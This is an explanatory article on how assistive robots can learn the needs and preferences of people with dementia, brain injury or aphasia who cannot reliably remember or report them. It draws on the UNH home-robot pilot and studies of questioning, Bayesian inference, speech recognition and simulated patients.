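# How assistive robots can learn the needs of people who cannot remember or report them

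## The problem and the people it concerns

Assistive robots help people with daily tasks. Some lift or fetch things, while others, called socially assistive robots, work mostly through speech, a screen and reminders. Both kinds have to find out what a person needs, usually by asking. Asking works badly for people with dementia, brain injury or little speech, who may have forgotten the answer, be unable to put it into words, or give a wrong answer without realizing it.

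The Associated Press report *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, May 2026) describes a couple who live with an assistive robot. Brian Marquis, 59, of Durham, New Hampshire, has dementia and has had a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012. His wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. Several times a day their robot, a Stretch 4 they call Robbie, rolls into the living room. It asks, "Do you want to exercise now? Please answer yes or no," and when Brian says yes, it plays a workout video on its screen. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water.

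The rest of the programme, which hangs on the couple's wall, includes medicine reminders, an evening routine, and washing prompts that start only after Brian has gone into the bathroom, according to O'Brien's longer text, *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (2026). The exercise session depends on his answer, while the washing prompt depends on where he is, and nobody asks him whether he has washed. "I can't remember to wash my face and my armpits," he told O'Brien. Brian can report the general problem, but he forgets to wash when the time comes, and the prompt reminds him then.

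### The New Hampshire pilot

Robbie comes from a University of New Hampshire (UNH) project led by the occupational therapist Sajay Arthanat and the computer scientist Momotaz Begum and funded by a $2.8 million grant from the US National Institute on Aging. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) described a plan to place robots with five families for about six months each, long enough for the illness to progress and the robot's routines to change with it. But *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging* (Arthanat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five couples who kept the robot for between one and six months. Four of the couples included a person with dementia, and the fifth volunteered to try an early prototype. All ten people were over 60 and their robots were the older Stretch 3, so the Marquises were presumably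 not among them.

The software first combines information from cameras, motion and door sensors, a map of the home and the family's instructions into a description of the current situation. For example, the description might state that the person is in the living room, the robot is on its charger, no alarm has gone off, and it is time for morning exercise. A planning program compares this description with the household's list of care routines. If one applies, the robot follows a behaviour tree (a branching plan of steps), which might have it drive to the person and play a recorded message. A routine can start at a set time, or when the person does something or enters a room. Sanborn reports that in one home the robot was to suggest a walk once the temperature passed 65 degrees Fahrenheit, and that in another the family needed an alert if a man with a healing hip fracture tried to get out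 of bed at night.

The researchers fitted all this by hand. Begum told Sanborn that general-purpose AI was not ready for robots that serve people directly, so her team learned what support each family wanted and adapted the software to it. Most of the robot's information therefore came from the families, before it gave its first prompt. One routine also relied on a guess about the person's state of mind, based on where he was standing. In *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, a UNH student project on two of the households, Downs describes a system that treats standing in front of the microwave for more than a set number of seconds as confusion. The robot then drives over and shows an instruction video.

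Routines set for fixed times soon proved unsuitable because days with dementia vary. One carer said they would not disturb a sleeping spouse for a reminder. The team changed the routines so that, for example, the morning routine began when the person woke.

Results came from three couples. Each carer set goals in consultation with the person they cared for, then scored the outcomes from −2 (much worse than expected) to +2 (much better). A man with mild Alzheimer's disease began taking his medication without his wife's prompting most of the time (+1), and made coffee unaided three or four days a week (0, as expected). In a household with severe dementia, a camera-based alert twice detected the person trying to get out of bed and helped to prevent it. The oldest couple's goals were in effect goals for the carer: giving the medicines, exercising together and going for a walk. These results are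 encouraging, but the volunteers already liked robots. The carers did the scoring and there was no comparison group, so the robot's effect cannot be separated from that of other changes in the home.

A randomised trial should give better evidence. The grant summary, NIH RePORTER's *Effectiveness and adoption of a Smart home-based social assistive robot*, describes an 18-month study of 60 pairs of carers and people with Alzheimer's disease, half of them with the robot. Every two months the researchers would measure the person's independence, safety and health, and the burden on the carer. UNH (2026) announced in September that the robot had received positive feedback in a series of home tests, but gave no trial figures. The grant runs until the end of July 2027, so an 18-month trial that started after January 2026 would outlast it.

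Arthanat described the project to Sanborn as one of the few, "if not the only", to put fully autonomous robots into the homes of people with dementia. At least one other project has now done so. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) left a robot for a week with each of nine people with dementia to lead daily sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of structured mental activities. Participants completed nearly half the sessions, often with a relative's help to get started. Much other work is still tested with people other than those it is meant for. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), for example, tested a medication robot for dementia care with healthy adults and people with a stake in such care.

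### Four reasons why asking fails

One of the New Hampshire carers asked the researchers how the system determines that someone has taken a medication. The patient may not remember. *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer's Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy* calls forgetful patients "poor historians" of when and how often they take their medicines. But taking a pill leaves evidence that can be recorded without relying on the patient's memory. *Is it possible to diagnose therapeutic adherence in mild cognitive impairment* (Barnestein-Fonseca, Guerrero-Pertiñez and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods of self-report with pill counts in a study of 387 patients. The New Hampshire team's original design, which UNH (2021) published with news of the grant, put a sensor by the pill bottle. If the bottle did not move, the robot would remind the patient, and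 after a few failed attempts it would alert a carer elsewhere.

With thirst, there may be nothing to remember, because a person can be short of water without noticing. *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis* reports that in elderly men the blood has to become more concentrated before thirst sets in. But *The sensitivity of the human thirst response to changes in plasma osmolality* found little sign of an age effect in carefully controlled experiments, and traced much of the common belief that thirst weakens with age to studies of hospital patients. Even so, older participants drank less than younger ones when dehydrated. On either account, "Are you thirsty?" is a poor question for a robot to ask if the answer does not reflect how much the person needs to drink. The need is also common. *Dehydration and Malnutrition* cites an earlier study in which 49 of 114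 patients on a geriatric ward were dehydrated. A record of past drinks helps somewhat, but the direct remedy is to offer a drink at intervals without waiting for the person to feel thirsty.

Someone in pain, by contrast, may feel it acutely but be unable to say so. The robot then has to rely on something else, such as a gesture, a picture the person can point to, a change in facial expression, or someone who can read the signs. *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings* reports that care professionals, when asked whether sensors might help to work out the needs of residents who do not speak, answered that skilled carers can already tell how a resident is feeling. That may be true of skilled carers who know the resident, but it doesn't help someone who is alone at home at night. Sometimes the person does speak and the robot fails to understand. In *In-Home Social Robots Design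 for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025) tested an earlier prototype with five people with dementia and found that its speech recognition frequently failed on what they said.

Finally, a person may have no settled wish to report. Whether a man wants to exercise now may depend on who asks, in what words, and whether he has just sat down. People also change their minds after trying something. One UNH participant was interested in a daily shoe reminder but then found it intrusive. Better sensors cannot detect a wish that has not formed, but it can help to show the options, let the person try one, and make it easy to stop.

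These problems vary with the person's condition. Someone with mild dementia can usually hold a conversation but forgets recent events. In moderate dementia, longer questions and choices also become hard, and in severe dementia little speech may remain. A brain injury at any age can damage memory or a person's awareness of their own difficulties, and these effects need not get steadily worse. Aphasia is a loss of language, most often after a stroke. Someone with aphasia may remember the morning and know what she wants but be unable to say it. People with profound intellectual disability may never have used speech, so there are no earlier statements of their wishes to look up. Many people, including Brian Marquis, have more than one of these conditions.

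### Needs and preferences

A *need* is something whose absence harms a person, whether or not they want it or know about it. A *stated preference* is a wish the person has deliberately expressed, now or in the past. An *inferred preference* is a wish that someone else, or a machine, attributes to the person from indirect evidence.

A person's need, stated preference and inferred preference can differ even over a cup of tea. Suppose a woman needs fluid because she has drunk almost nothing since breakfast. The robot offers her water and she says no, which is her stated preference. Its records show that she goes to the kettle at four most afternoons, and it is now four, so the software infers that she would like tea. If that is right, tea would meet her need and she would be glad of it. But she may go to the kettle at four because her husband used to come home then. A robot that acted only on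 her need would keep pressing water on her, while acting only on her refusal would leave her without enough fluid. People with dementia interviewed for *How do people living with dementia perceive eating and drinking difficulties* would generally accept encouragement to eat and drink, but not against their wishes.

Designers have to settle such conflicts in code, sometimes without saying so. The robot in *Exploring home robot capabilities by medium fidelity prototyping* (2017) drove to where sensors had detected something unusual, such as a possible fall, and asked whether it should call emergency services. If the person said yes, or didn't answer in time, it announced that it had called for help. If the person said no, it returned to its starting point. The design accounts for someone who cannot answer, but not for someone who says no because she is confused or has forgotten that she fell.

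### The missing ground truth

Software that learns about people normally gets corrections from them, as when a listener skips a song or a customer sends back the wrong shoes. The *ground truth* is the correct answer used to check an estimate, and for most questions about what a person wants or feels, that person supplies it. An assistive robot cannot rely on this when the person it helps cannot remember or report the answer. If the robot wrongly registers a missed dose and issues a reminder, a man who remembers taking the pill will object, but one who doesn't may take a second pill, and the software will log a successful reminder.

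One way round this is to simulate a person whose condition is already known. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) used a language model to play a person with dementia, and the researchers could set the person's forgetfulness, confusion, anger and disengagement as numbers. A second program played the robot carer. At one point it mistook the simulated person's behaviour for forgetfulness because the behaviour did not follow the steps of the task. With a real person, there would be no such numbers to check that judgement against. To answer the carer's question about medication, the New Hampshire team used a daily checklist and software that recognises actions such as pill-taking on camera. Either the carer or the person with dementia could fill in the checklist, so it could still depend on the self-report it was meant to corroborate.

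How much information is missing depends on what the robot needs to know. A pill count shows that a tablet has left the box, but not that anyone swallowed it. The concentration of dissolved particles in the blood is a good measure of dehydration, and *Narrative Review of Low-Intake Dehydration in Older Adults* describes it as objective but underused, but a household robot cannot take blood. Pain has no comparable test. Studies that have a reference measure also tend to leave out people who cannot remember or report their needs. *Hydration Status in Geriatric Patients* excluded anyone who scored below 23 out of 30 on a standard test of memory and thinking. The care-home research in *Beverage Intake and Drinking Patterns* included specialist dementia homes and used blood samples, but its researchers expected to recruit more of the most able residents. Even the New Hampshire pilot sought participants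 who could understand the robot and respond to it, and it directed the prompts to the carer for those in severe stages.

Without a correct answer to consult, a robot can still hold a claim as more or less probable and revise it as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. It begins with the probability of the claim before the evidence (the *prior*), takes account of how much more often such evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false, and yields a revised probability (the *posterior*). For a claim H and a piece of evidence E:

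P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The bar reads "given", and P(E) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, whether or not the claim is true.

In *An Ecologically Valid, Longitudinal, and Unbiased Assessment of Treatment Efficacy*, overall compliance was 77% among six people with cognitive impairment who used an electronic pillbox. *A systematic review of medication non-adherence in persons with dementia* lists a larger study with similar figures from pill counts, 70% and 73% depending on the severity of the impairment. Before asking a man whether he has taken today's pill, a robot might therefore put the chance that he has at 77%. Suppose, for illustration, that he says yes on 90% of the days when he has taken it and on 60% of the days when he hasn't. If he says yes today, the probability rises only to 83%. Now suppose a sensor detects no movement of the pill bottle, which happens on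 5% of the days when he takes the pill (because the sensor fails, say) and on 90% of the days when he misses it. If the sensor's errors are independent of his, the probability drops to about 22%, and a reminder or a call to the carer starts to look sensible.

The 90% and 60% figures are the weak point. To estimate them, someone has to compare this man's answers with the truth over many days. A relative could do this for pills by counting what is left in the box. Pain and loneliness can't be checked this way, so the figures have to come from other patients, usually less impaired ones, or from the judgement of people who know him.

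## Asking the person

A robot can detect some kinds of bad answer but will accept others as good, so it helps to look at how answers go wrong before estimating how often a person says yes when the true answer is no.

### How answers go wrong

Suppose a robot asks a woman with dementia what she had for lunch. She may say nothing, offer a vague guess such as "the usual", or give only a fragment, such as that it was hot and she ate it with a spoon. She may also confabulate, which means giving a false answer in good faith, often with confidence. For example, she may say that she had fish with her sister, who lives abroad. If the robot asks instead whether she had soup, she may say yes to be polite and end the conversation.

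A robot can record silence or a vague reply as a missing answer, but a partial answer holds information that software easily loses. When Akinrintoyo and Salomons tried their prototype with five people with dementia, an 89-year-old woman struggled to name the famous places on the screen but could describe them in detail. Another said she had worked in most of the buildings but could no longer remember their names. The pictures prompted her to talk about her career, and her carer learned new things about her. The software, however, looked for nouns that matched a list of correct answers, and it marked people wrong for saying "Parliament" when the list had "Palace of Westminster".

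Confabulation and yes-saying are harder to catch because the answers look complete, and a human interviewer may not notice the problem either. King, Tsevat and Roberts (2009), in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health*, asked 165 people with cerebral aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries in the brain) to value their own health in several ways. Eleven of them scored as cognitively impaired. Their answers on some tasks were far more scattered than other people's, yet the researchers found no link between impairment and visible difficulty in understanding or finishing the tasks. They also cite earlier work in which people with lower cognitive scores were more likely to give every imaginary illness the same value as perfect health. Such replies are prompt and consistent but reveal almost nothing about what the person prefers.

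Clinicians sometimes test for confabulation by asking about something the patient has no way of knowing. *Exploring the Viability of Socially Assistive Robots for At-Home Cognitive Monitoring* (Luperto, Romeo et al., 2024) describes robots that asked such questions in the homes of ten older people in Italy and Spain, where they stayed for at least ten weeks. One question was what the person in the next seat had been wearing on the participant's last bus ride. A person with a sound memory finds this odd, while someone who confabulates may make up an answer. Within days, participants were complaining about the robot's weird questions, so the researchers removed them. Luperto and colleagues point out that the complaints were a healthy sign, but a robot that needs people's goodwill for months can't ask many questions of this kind. The study also couldn't show whether the questions would catch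 a real confabulation, because none of the participants had any cognitive impairment.

### The same question a week later

Many of a person's answers can't be checked for truth, but asking the same question again shows whether the person gives the same answer. *Evaluating ‘living well’ with mild-to-moderate dementia* (Clare, Pentecost and colleagues, 2023) describes the IDEAL My Life Questionnaire, which the researchers developed with people who had dementia. It has ten statements about how life feels at present, each with five possible answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". During testing, 45 people responded to a 12-statement version twice, usually about a week apart.

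The correlation between first and second answers ranged from 0.38 for the least steady statement to 0.81 for the steadiest. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in second answers that first answers account for, which was 14% for the least steady statement and 65% for the steadiest. The total score over the final ten statements had a correlation of 0.76, because chance variations in single answers partly cancel out when added together. Robots usually ask one question and act on the reply, so the correlations for single statements are more relevant to them.

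Some of the change was probably genuine. Several participants said their answers would depend on how they felt that day, and a retest cannot show whether an answer changed because of mood or because it was unreliable. It helps to compare their consistency with other people's. In *Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool*, Dassel, Utz and colleagues (2019) gave their LEAD Guide, a questionnaire about values and care near the end of life, to people with early-stage dementia and to healthy older adults. Both groups completed it twice, about 15 days apart.

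| Scale in the LEAD Guide | Retest correlation, early dementia | Retest correlation, healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about being a burden | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Quality of life over length of life | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Preference for deciding alone | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Use of life-prolonging measures | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Controlling the timing of death | 0.77 | 0.81 |

People with dementia and healthy adults differed surprisingly little in how consistently they answered between rounds, and the people with dementia were more consistent on the scale for life-prolonging measures. But only 28 of the 38 people with dementia finished both rounds, compared with 150 of the 153 healthy adults, and those who dropped out may well have found the questionnaire hardest. The volunteers were also well educated and able to complete a long form online. Dassel and colleagues' results support trusting what people with early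 dementia report about their values, but provide little evidence about people who forget the start of a question before it ends.

The form of the question matters too. King and colleagues asked people what risk of immediate death they would accept for a cure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of their spread) was 0.39 in the impaired group and 0.21 in the rest. When people only had to mark their present health on a line between "death" and "perfect health", the standard deviations were almost the same, at 0.21 and 0.20 respectively. With only 11 impaired patients, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that imagining a trade-off demands more of a damaged memory than judging one's present health. Similarly, *Unmet needs and nursing home placements in Black, Latino, and White people* cites earlier research which found that people with mild-to-moderate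 impairment answer accurately about their background and basic preferences. Its own interviews included only residents who could hear and speak clearly.

A consistent answer can still be false. Someone may confabulate the same lunch every week, and someone who agrees with everything will agree again next time. The My Life Questionnaire may be affected by such agreement, because all its statements are positive and the typical answer to every one was "agree". The people with dementia who helped to design it wanted no negative statements, and research supports their choice, since mixing positive and negative statements makes a questionnaire harder to answer and less reliable. But leaving out the negative ones also removes the easiest way to spot someone who agrees with everything. People with higher scores did have fewer signs of depression (a correlation of −0.58) and less loneliness (−0.42)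 on separate scales, which a habit of agreeing alone would be unlikely to produce.

### When people can answer again

A robot's software might reasonably keep a setting for each person that says whether to ask them or someone else. It would be a mistake to change the setting once and leave it, because some people become able to answer for themselves again. Block and Roberts (2025), in *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion of Nursing Home Resident Care*, looked at 357,321 residents of US nursing homes whose preferences for care and activities were recorded twice in 2019. For 40,799 of them, a different kind of respondent answered the second time. Of these changes, 31.8% were from the resident to a relative and 14% from the resident to a member of staff. But 21.8% were from a relative back to the resident and 12% from staff back to the resident, which together make up about a third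 of the changes, or nearly 13,800 people.

Among residents who took over answering from a relative, 46.5% had dementia, not much lower than the 50% among those who handed over to one. Block and Roberts found that cognition had improved in residents who resumed answering, but did not find out why. One plausible cause is recovery from an infection or an operation, since both can leave an older person confused for a time.

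A person's abilities can also change within a day or two. De Sabbata (2020), in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons*, notes that someone who seems lost on one day may be fully aware on another, so a finding of incapacity may need revising the next day. Some people can express a wish once they are in a quieter room or have heard the choice in simpler words. If a robot gets no answer at six in the evening with the television on, the reason may be the conditions that evening, so it should try again in the morning before it gives up on asking.

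### What a "yes" is worth

The robot might instead ask the pill question of a man who says yes more readily. The numbers here are invented. Before asking, the robot estimates a 0.70 probability that he has taken the pill. He says yes with probability 0.9 if he has taken it and 0.7 if he hasn't.

Bayes' rule is easier to apply here in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

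odds after "yes" = odds before × P(yes | taken) / P(yes | not taken)

Suppose a robot puts the probability that a man has taken his pill at 0.70, and he says "yes" 90% of the time when he has taken it and 70% of the time when he hasn't. The odds before asking are 7 to 3. A "yes" multiplies them by 0.9/0.7, giving 3 to 1, which raises the probability only to 0.75. A "no" is rarer and has more effect, so it deserves attention. He says it 10% of the time when he has taken the pill and 30% when he hasn't, which changes the odds to 7 to 9 and lowers the probability to 0.44. If he answered reliably, saying "yes" 95% of the time when he had taken the pill and 5% when he hadn't, a "yes" would raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.98 and a "no" would lower it to 0.11.

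Asking the first man again a minute later usually adds little information, because the same false memory or the same politeness produces both answers. A second "yes" would bring the probability to 0.79 if the two answers were independent, but they hardly ever are. Repetition is more useful for learning about wishes than about events. If a woman says on four different afternoons that she would rather sit by the window, her answers come from four different moods and perhaps four different states of alertness, so their agreement is evidence of a lasting preference.

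The robot's log could provide real values in place of 0.9 and 0.7. The system that Luperto and colleagues used recorded what people did on its tablet, and the robot could ask, for instance, whether someone had played cards in the last three days. Comparing such answers with the log over some weeks would show how often a person's "yes" was true. That rate might not hold for pills, because people may have stronger reasons to claim they have taken them.

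Comparing the man's answers with a pill count takes time. If he misses three doses in ten, the robot needs more than two months to see 20 missed doses. Even then, an observed false-yes rate of 0.7 would be uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, and his memory may have changed since the counting began. A designer will have to start from a cautious guess at the rate and adjust it slowly.

### Wording the question

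*Development of a Quantitative Preference Instrument for Person-Centered Dementia Care* (Mohr, Rädke and colleagues, 2022) describes how people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia responded to a survey about care. The researchers tested it with 11 people, one after another, and revised it along the way. The first interview took an hour and 23 minutes. Long questions made people stop and reread. Page numbers in the form "page 3 of 20" overwhelmed the first participant, so the researchers printed only the page number. Some people had expected a test and wanted to do well, so the researchers added a note to the title page, in bold, underlined type, that the survey isn't a test.

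One participant kept rereading every example in the survey, so the researchers cut the examples and left only headings such as "social exchange". Reading time fell, but the next participants no longer understood what they were choosing between, so the researchers put the examples back. Short questions are not always easier to answer. For example, "Shall we ring Anna, or would you like to sit in the garden with the others?" may be easier than "Would you like some company?"

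Participants were also unsure whether to answer for now or for later. Mohr and colleagues told them to answer from today's point of view, which might change. The people who helped design the My Life Questionnaire also chose to ask how people felt at the time, rather than over a past period. A robot can usually rephrase a question to ask about the present. For example, someone who has forgotten whether her knee hurt yesterday may know whether it hurts when she stands up.

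When the robot needs to know about the past, it can help by offering possible answers. Psychologists distinguish recall, which is retrieving an answer unaided, from recognition, which is picking it out from several options. "What did you have for lunch?" requires recall, while "Was it soup or a sandwich?" requires only recognition. However, offering options makes it easier to mistake a guess for a memory. Someone with no memory of lunch will be right half the time when there are two options, and a quarter of the time when there are four. An unprompted "soup" is much better evidence that the person had soup. A sensible order is to ask an open question, wait, then give a cue ("it was hot, and you had a spoon"), and offer options only if that fails. The robot should record which kind of question got the answer.

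When a robot offers options aloud, a person may also repeat the last one because it is the only one she still remembers. Asking again later in the reverse order would reveal this. If she says "sandwich" when it comes last and "soup" when soup comes last, her answers reflect the order of the options, not what she wants for lunch. Such repeats should be rare, however. Mohr and colleagues put some comparisons to their participants twice, and two people reversed their choice, but the researchers cut several repeats after the dementia nurses who advised the study warned that too many would irritate people.

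Timing also affects whether a question gets answered. The robots in the study by Luperto and colleagues asked a few questions each week from a list of 24 short ones, after first checking whether the person had time. Of 251 scheduled questions, the participants answered 89 and put off 43. The other 119 failed because the robot could not reach the person or misunderstood what they said, someone had switched the system off, or nobody was home. One participant answered 16 of 22 questions and another 2 of 30. If people were out, the system waited and asked them when they got back, but by then they were busy with other things. This would presumably be an even worse moment for someone with dementia, who may find it hard to keep a question in mind while taking off a coat.

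### Choosing which question to ask

A robot told to fetch "a drink" from a table with several drinks on it can ask about their colour, size, labels or something else. Engineers often choose the question by its *information gain*, the amount of uncertainty it is expected to remove. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) combines information gain with a measure of how easily people can answer.

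Their method treats all N candidate objects as equally likely at the start. The uncertainty, or entropy, is then

H(C) = log N

If the logarithm is to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is what a fair either-or question can settle. The information gain of asking about a feature *a*, such as colour, is the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty left after the answer:

IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a)

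With four drinks on the table, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If all four have different colours, asking about colour removes all of it. If two are large and two small, asking about size removes 1 bit, and if all are the same size it removes none. The robot asks about the feature that removes the most uncertainty. When several features tie, it picks the one that people find easiest to remember. To identify the most memorable features, the researchers showed pictures of objects to 1,200 people online, hid the pictures, and asked them to rank the features by how memorable and useful they were. The words on an object and its colour ranked high. For soft toys, which carry no words, shape ranked first. Size and material ranked low throughout.

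The robot's question then names the options, as in "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" In an online trial with 120 photographed scenes, answers to such questions led to the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when a language model could ask any question and 73.7% when it had to pick a single feature by itself. Participants also ranked the new method's questions easiest to answer.

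These participants were members of the general public looking at a picture, and each saw only the first question of what would normally be an exchange. Terashima and colleagues leave recovery from wrong answers to future work. A more basic problem for people with dementia is that the formula assumes they will answer correctly and uses ease of answering only to break ties. A question with four options therefore always ranks above one with two if it divides the drinks more finely.

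That can be wrong when a person answers some questions less reliably than others. Suppose a woman is choosing between tea, coffee, juice and water. In this example, also with invented figures, her answer to "Hot or cold?" matches what she wants 95% of the time. When she is asked to choose among all four drinks, her answer matches 70% of the time, and her errors fall evenly on the other three. Without errors, the four-way question would yield twice as much information as "Hot or cold?" With them, it yields only 0.64 bits, compared with 0.71 for "Hot or cold?" The robot should therefore ask "Hot or cold?" first and then offer the two drinks that remain.

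The same measure applies to the pill question. An answer from the man who says yes too readily provides 0.04 bits of information, while one from the reliable answerer provides 0.62. If the robot had those figures, it could tell that it would learn very little from the first man's answer. Whether it should ask him anyway depends on how serious a wrong decision would be.

### Pictures and objects

Talking Mats, a communication tool developed in Scotland, uses pictures, which stay in view, unlike spoken words. The person places picture cards, of activities or foods for example, on a mat under a symbol for liking, disliking or being unsure. They don't have to find words or hold several options in memory, and they can look over the finished mat and move a card that is in the wrong place. A carer can photograph the mat and repeat the exercise another day. The pictures need testing, though. Mohr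 and colleagues had to change some of the icons they drew for their survey after seeing how people with dementia interpreted them.

Someone who no longer understands pictures can be shown the actual things to choose from. *Views and Experiences of Dementia in People With Intellectual Disabilities*, a review of interview and observation studies, describes a man called Jim who got excited, nodded and smiled when his carer made the signs for Chinese rice. Other people in the review chose their clothes, their bedtime or which bathroom to use, and one woman showed what she thought of a group activity by walking away.

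Behaviour analysts have turned this sort of choosing into a procedure called a paired-stimulus preference assessment. The assessor puts two objects in front of the person, say a magazine and a ball of wool, and notes which one she reaches for. After trying every pair, the assessor ranks the objects by how often the person chose each. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n objects, so six objects need 15 trials and ten need 45, which would be too many for one sitting with most people who have dementia. Each object has to appear equally often on the left and on the right, because some people always take the nearer one, and after a stroke some do not notice things on one side. The assessor also has to allow for the person taking neither object, because otherwise the ranking will show a preference for wool over magazines when she wants to be left alone.

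Asking someone to choose between objects in pairs lets a robot check whether the answers are consistent. If a woman chooses tea over juice, juice over water, and water over tea, her choices form a circle, and at least one of them does not reflect a settled order. Six objects form 20 sets of three. Someone choosing at random will produce a circle in an average of five of these sets, and someone with a firm order of preference will produce none. A robot can count circles without knowing the right answers, but it can't tell whether the circles come from confusion, indifference between similar things, or a change of mind during the session.

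Mohr and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this check. In their survey, people compared six aspects of care in pairs, saying which mattered more and by how much. If someone finds company twice as important as exercise, and exercise three times as important as memory training, she should find company six times as important as memory training. The *consistency ratio* measures how far the answers depart from this pattern. It is 0 for a perfect fit and about 1 for random answers. Researchers usually want a ratio below 0.1 or 0.2 but may accept 0.3 for people with cognitive impairment. The 11 participants ranged from 0.08 to 0.86, and their combined answers came to 0.37. At least one person met even the stricter limit, while another, who called the survey rather difficult, answered almost at random, so an average for "people with dementia" would have described neither of them. Having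 to say "by how much" probably made the survey harder, and a person who chooses by reaching for a cup doesn't have to do that.

### Hearing the answer

A robot can't use even a good answer if its speech recognition fails. In the trial with five people with dementia, Akinrintoyo and Salomons counted how often the software failed to recognize a response. The failure rates were 44%, 52%, 59% and 100% for the four participants with available figures, compared with 4%, 15% and 37% for three dementia professionals who tried the same robot.

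The man with the 100% failure rate was 87, spoke quietly and needed a long time to understand a question. The robot often carried on with its script while he was trying to speak. Other participants mumbled or paused to search for a word, and the software treated the pause as the end of their speech. When the robot failed to hear them, people slowed down and spoke more clearly, but those with dementia soon went back to their usual way of talking.

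Such failures also make the robot's assessment of the person less accurate. The 89-year-old woman gave six correct answers out of 11, but the robot counted only four. It also missed two correct answers from each of two of the three professionals, so dementia was not the only cause. A robot that estimates a person's reliability from what it hears will attribute its own errors to the person's memory, and may then stop asking them. The log should record "did not answer" separately from "answered, but the software could not make it out".

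Some remedies are simple. The robot can wait longer before it treats a silence as the end of an answer, though this slows the conversation. It can repeat what it heard and ask whether that is right, although a person who tends to say yes will often confirm a mistake. It can show the question on a screen. The 87-year-old man kept reading the text to follow, but one of the professionals warned that words on a tablet might cause difficulty in later stages of dementia. For simple questions, the robot can avoid speech. The robots used by Luperto and colleagues had a green and a red button as well as a microphone. Having another person in the room also helps. The man's carer reminded him to speak up, which the robot could not do tactfully.

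### Simulated respondents

Testing questions on people with dementia is slow and can distress them, which is another reason to simulate them. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) uses a language model to play a person with dementia receiving help with a daily task. The user sets the severity of the dementia, the place and the task, and acts as the carer. The simulated person replies in words and short descriptions of behaviour. Users rated the realism of each reply from 1 to 5 and generally found the behaviour moderately to highly plausible, though ratings varied with the scenario. The researchers intend the simulator partly for developing care robots.

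Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, wanted finer control over the simulated patient's impairment and its severity. They had a language model write pairs of instructions and replies, one impaired and one healthy. In the impaired reply to "Did you have a good day yesterday?", the patient mentions reading some books at home and then wonders whether it was at school. The researchers recorded a second model's internal activity on each pair and averaged the differences between the impaired and healthy versions. The result is a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to an impairment such as poor memory. At each step as the model writes its answer, the program adds this vector with a probability equal to the severity setting. At 0.1 the simulated patient makes occasional mistakes, and at 0.9 nearly every phrase is affected.

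Human judges who read the dialogues identified the intended problem in 84% of cases, compared with 68% for the best other method, and they nearly always ranked mild, moderate and severe versions correctly. They sometimes mistook memory problems for reasoning problems, which also happens with real people.

Simulators like these are useful for finding faults in a robot's dialogue. A developer can run a thousand conversations overnight and check whether the software treats a fragmentary answer as no answer, or accepts a "yes" that contradicts the previous sentence. The simulated patient that Zhang and colleagues built communicates only in text, so it cannot reproduce the quiet voices and long pauses that made the speech recognition fail. Its severity setting does not correspond to any clinical score, and the judges were volunteers from the researchers' own group and their colleagues. The most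 fundamental limitation is that a language model generates the impaired replies. If a simulated man says yes to 70% of questions about pills he has not taken, that rate is not evidence of how often real patients would do the same.

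## Asking family and care staff

When someone can't answer for herself, or her answers are too unreliable to act on, a relative or care worker usually answers for her as a *proxy*. A good proxy knows things that a robot could not learn from its sensors in months. A son may know that his mother worked night shifts for thirty years and has never wanted breakfast before ten. A care worker may know that a man who pats the arm of his chair wants to stand up, which the robot can't tell from the movement and the man can't explain.

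### How a robot takes in what carers know

The simplest way is to interview the carers during set-up, turn their answers into settings, and correct the settings when a routine goes wrong, as the New Hampshire team did. But a setting can leave out the reason behind it. "Wake him at eight" could reflect a man's lifelong habit or the time his wife leaves for work, and if the robot stores only the time, nobody can later tell which. The robot should also store who asked for the setting, when and why.

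A robot can also learn from a carer's example. CARESSER, a system that combines a questionnaire with demonstrations, was tested with 22 older adults who had mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The patients had to pick five numbered tokens out of fifteen and put them in order. Before each patient started, a therapist scored from 0 to 5 how likely that patient was to make a correct move at various points, and the software turned the scores into probabilities. The therapist then demonstrated by running six rounds of the exercise with the patient, choosing among seven levels of help that ranged from a reminder to take a turn to handing over the right token.

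From this the software built one model of how the patient responded to help and another of how the therapist gave it. It simulated many sessions with the two models and applied *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works back from someone's choices to a scoring rule that would make those choices the best ones. The rule then determined how much help the robot gave. About a week later the robot ran six rounds itself, and after each round the software revised its probabilities:

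new estimate = 0.4 × old estimate + 0.6 × estimate from the latest round

The therapist rated the robot's choices of help at 3.5 out of 5 on average in the first round and 4.8 in the last. Patients needed 9.4 attempts per round with the robot and 11.6 with the therapist, but they always worked with the robot second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Because the therapist also gave the demonstrations, his ratings show that the robot learned to help as he would have wished, but not whether he was right about what the patients needed.

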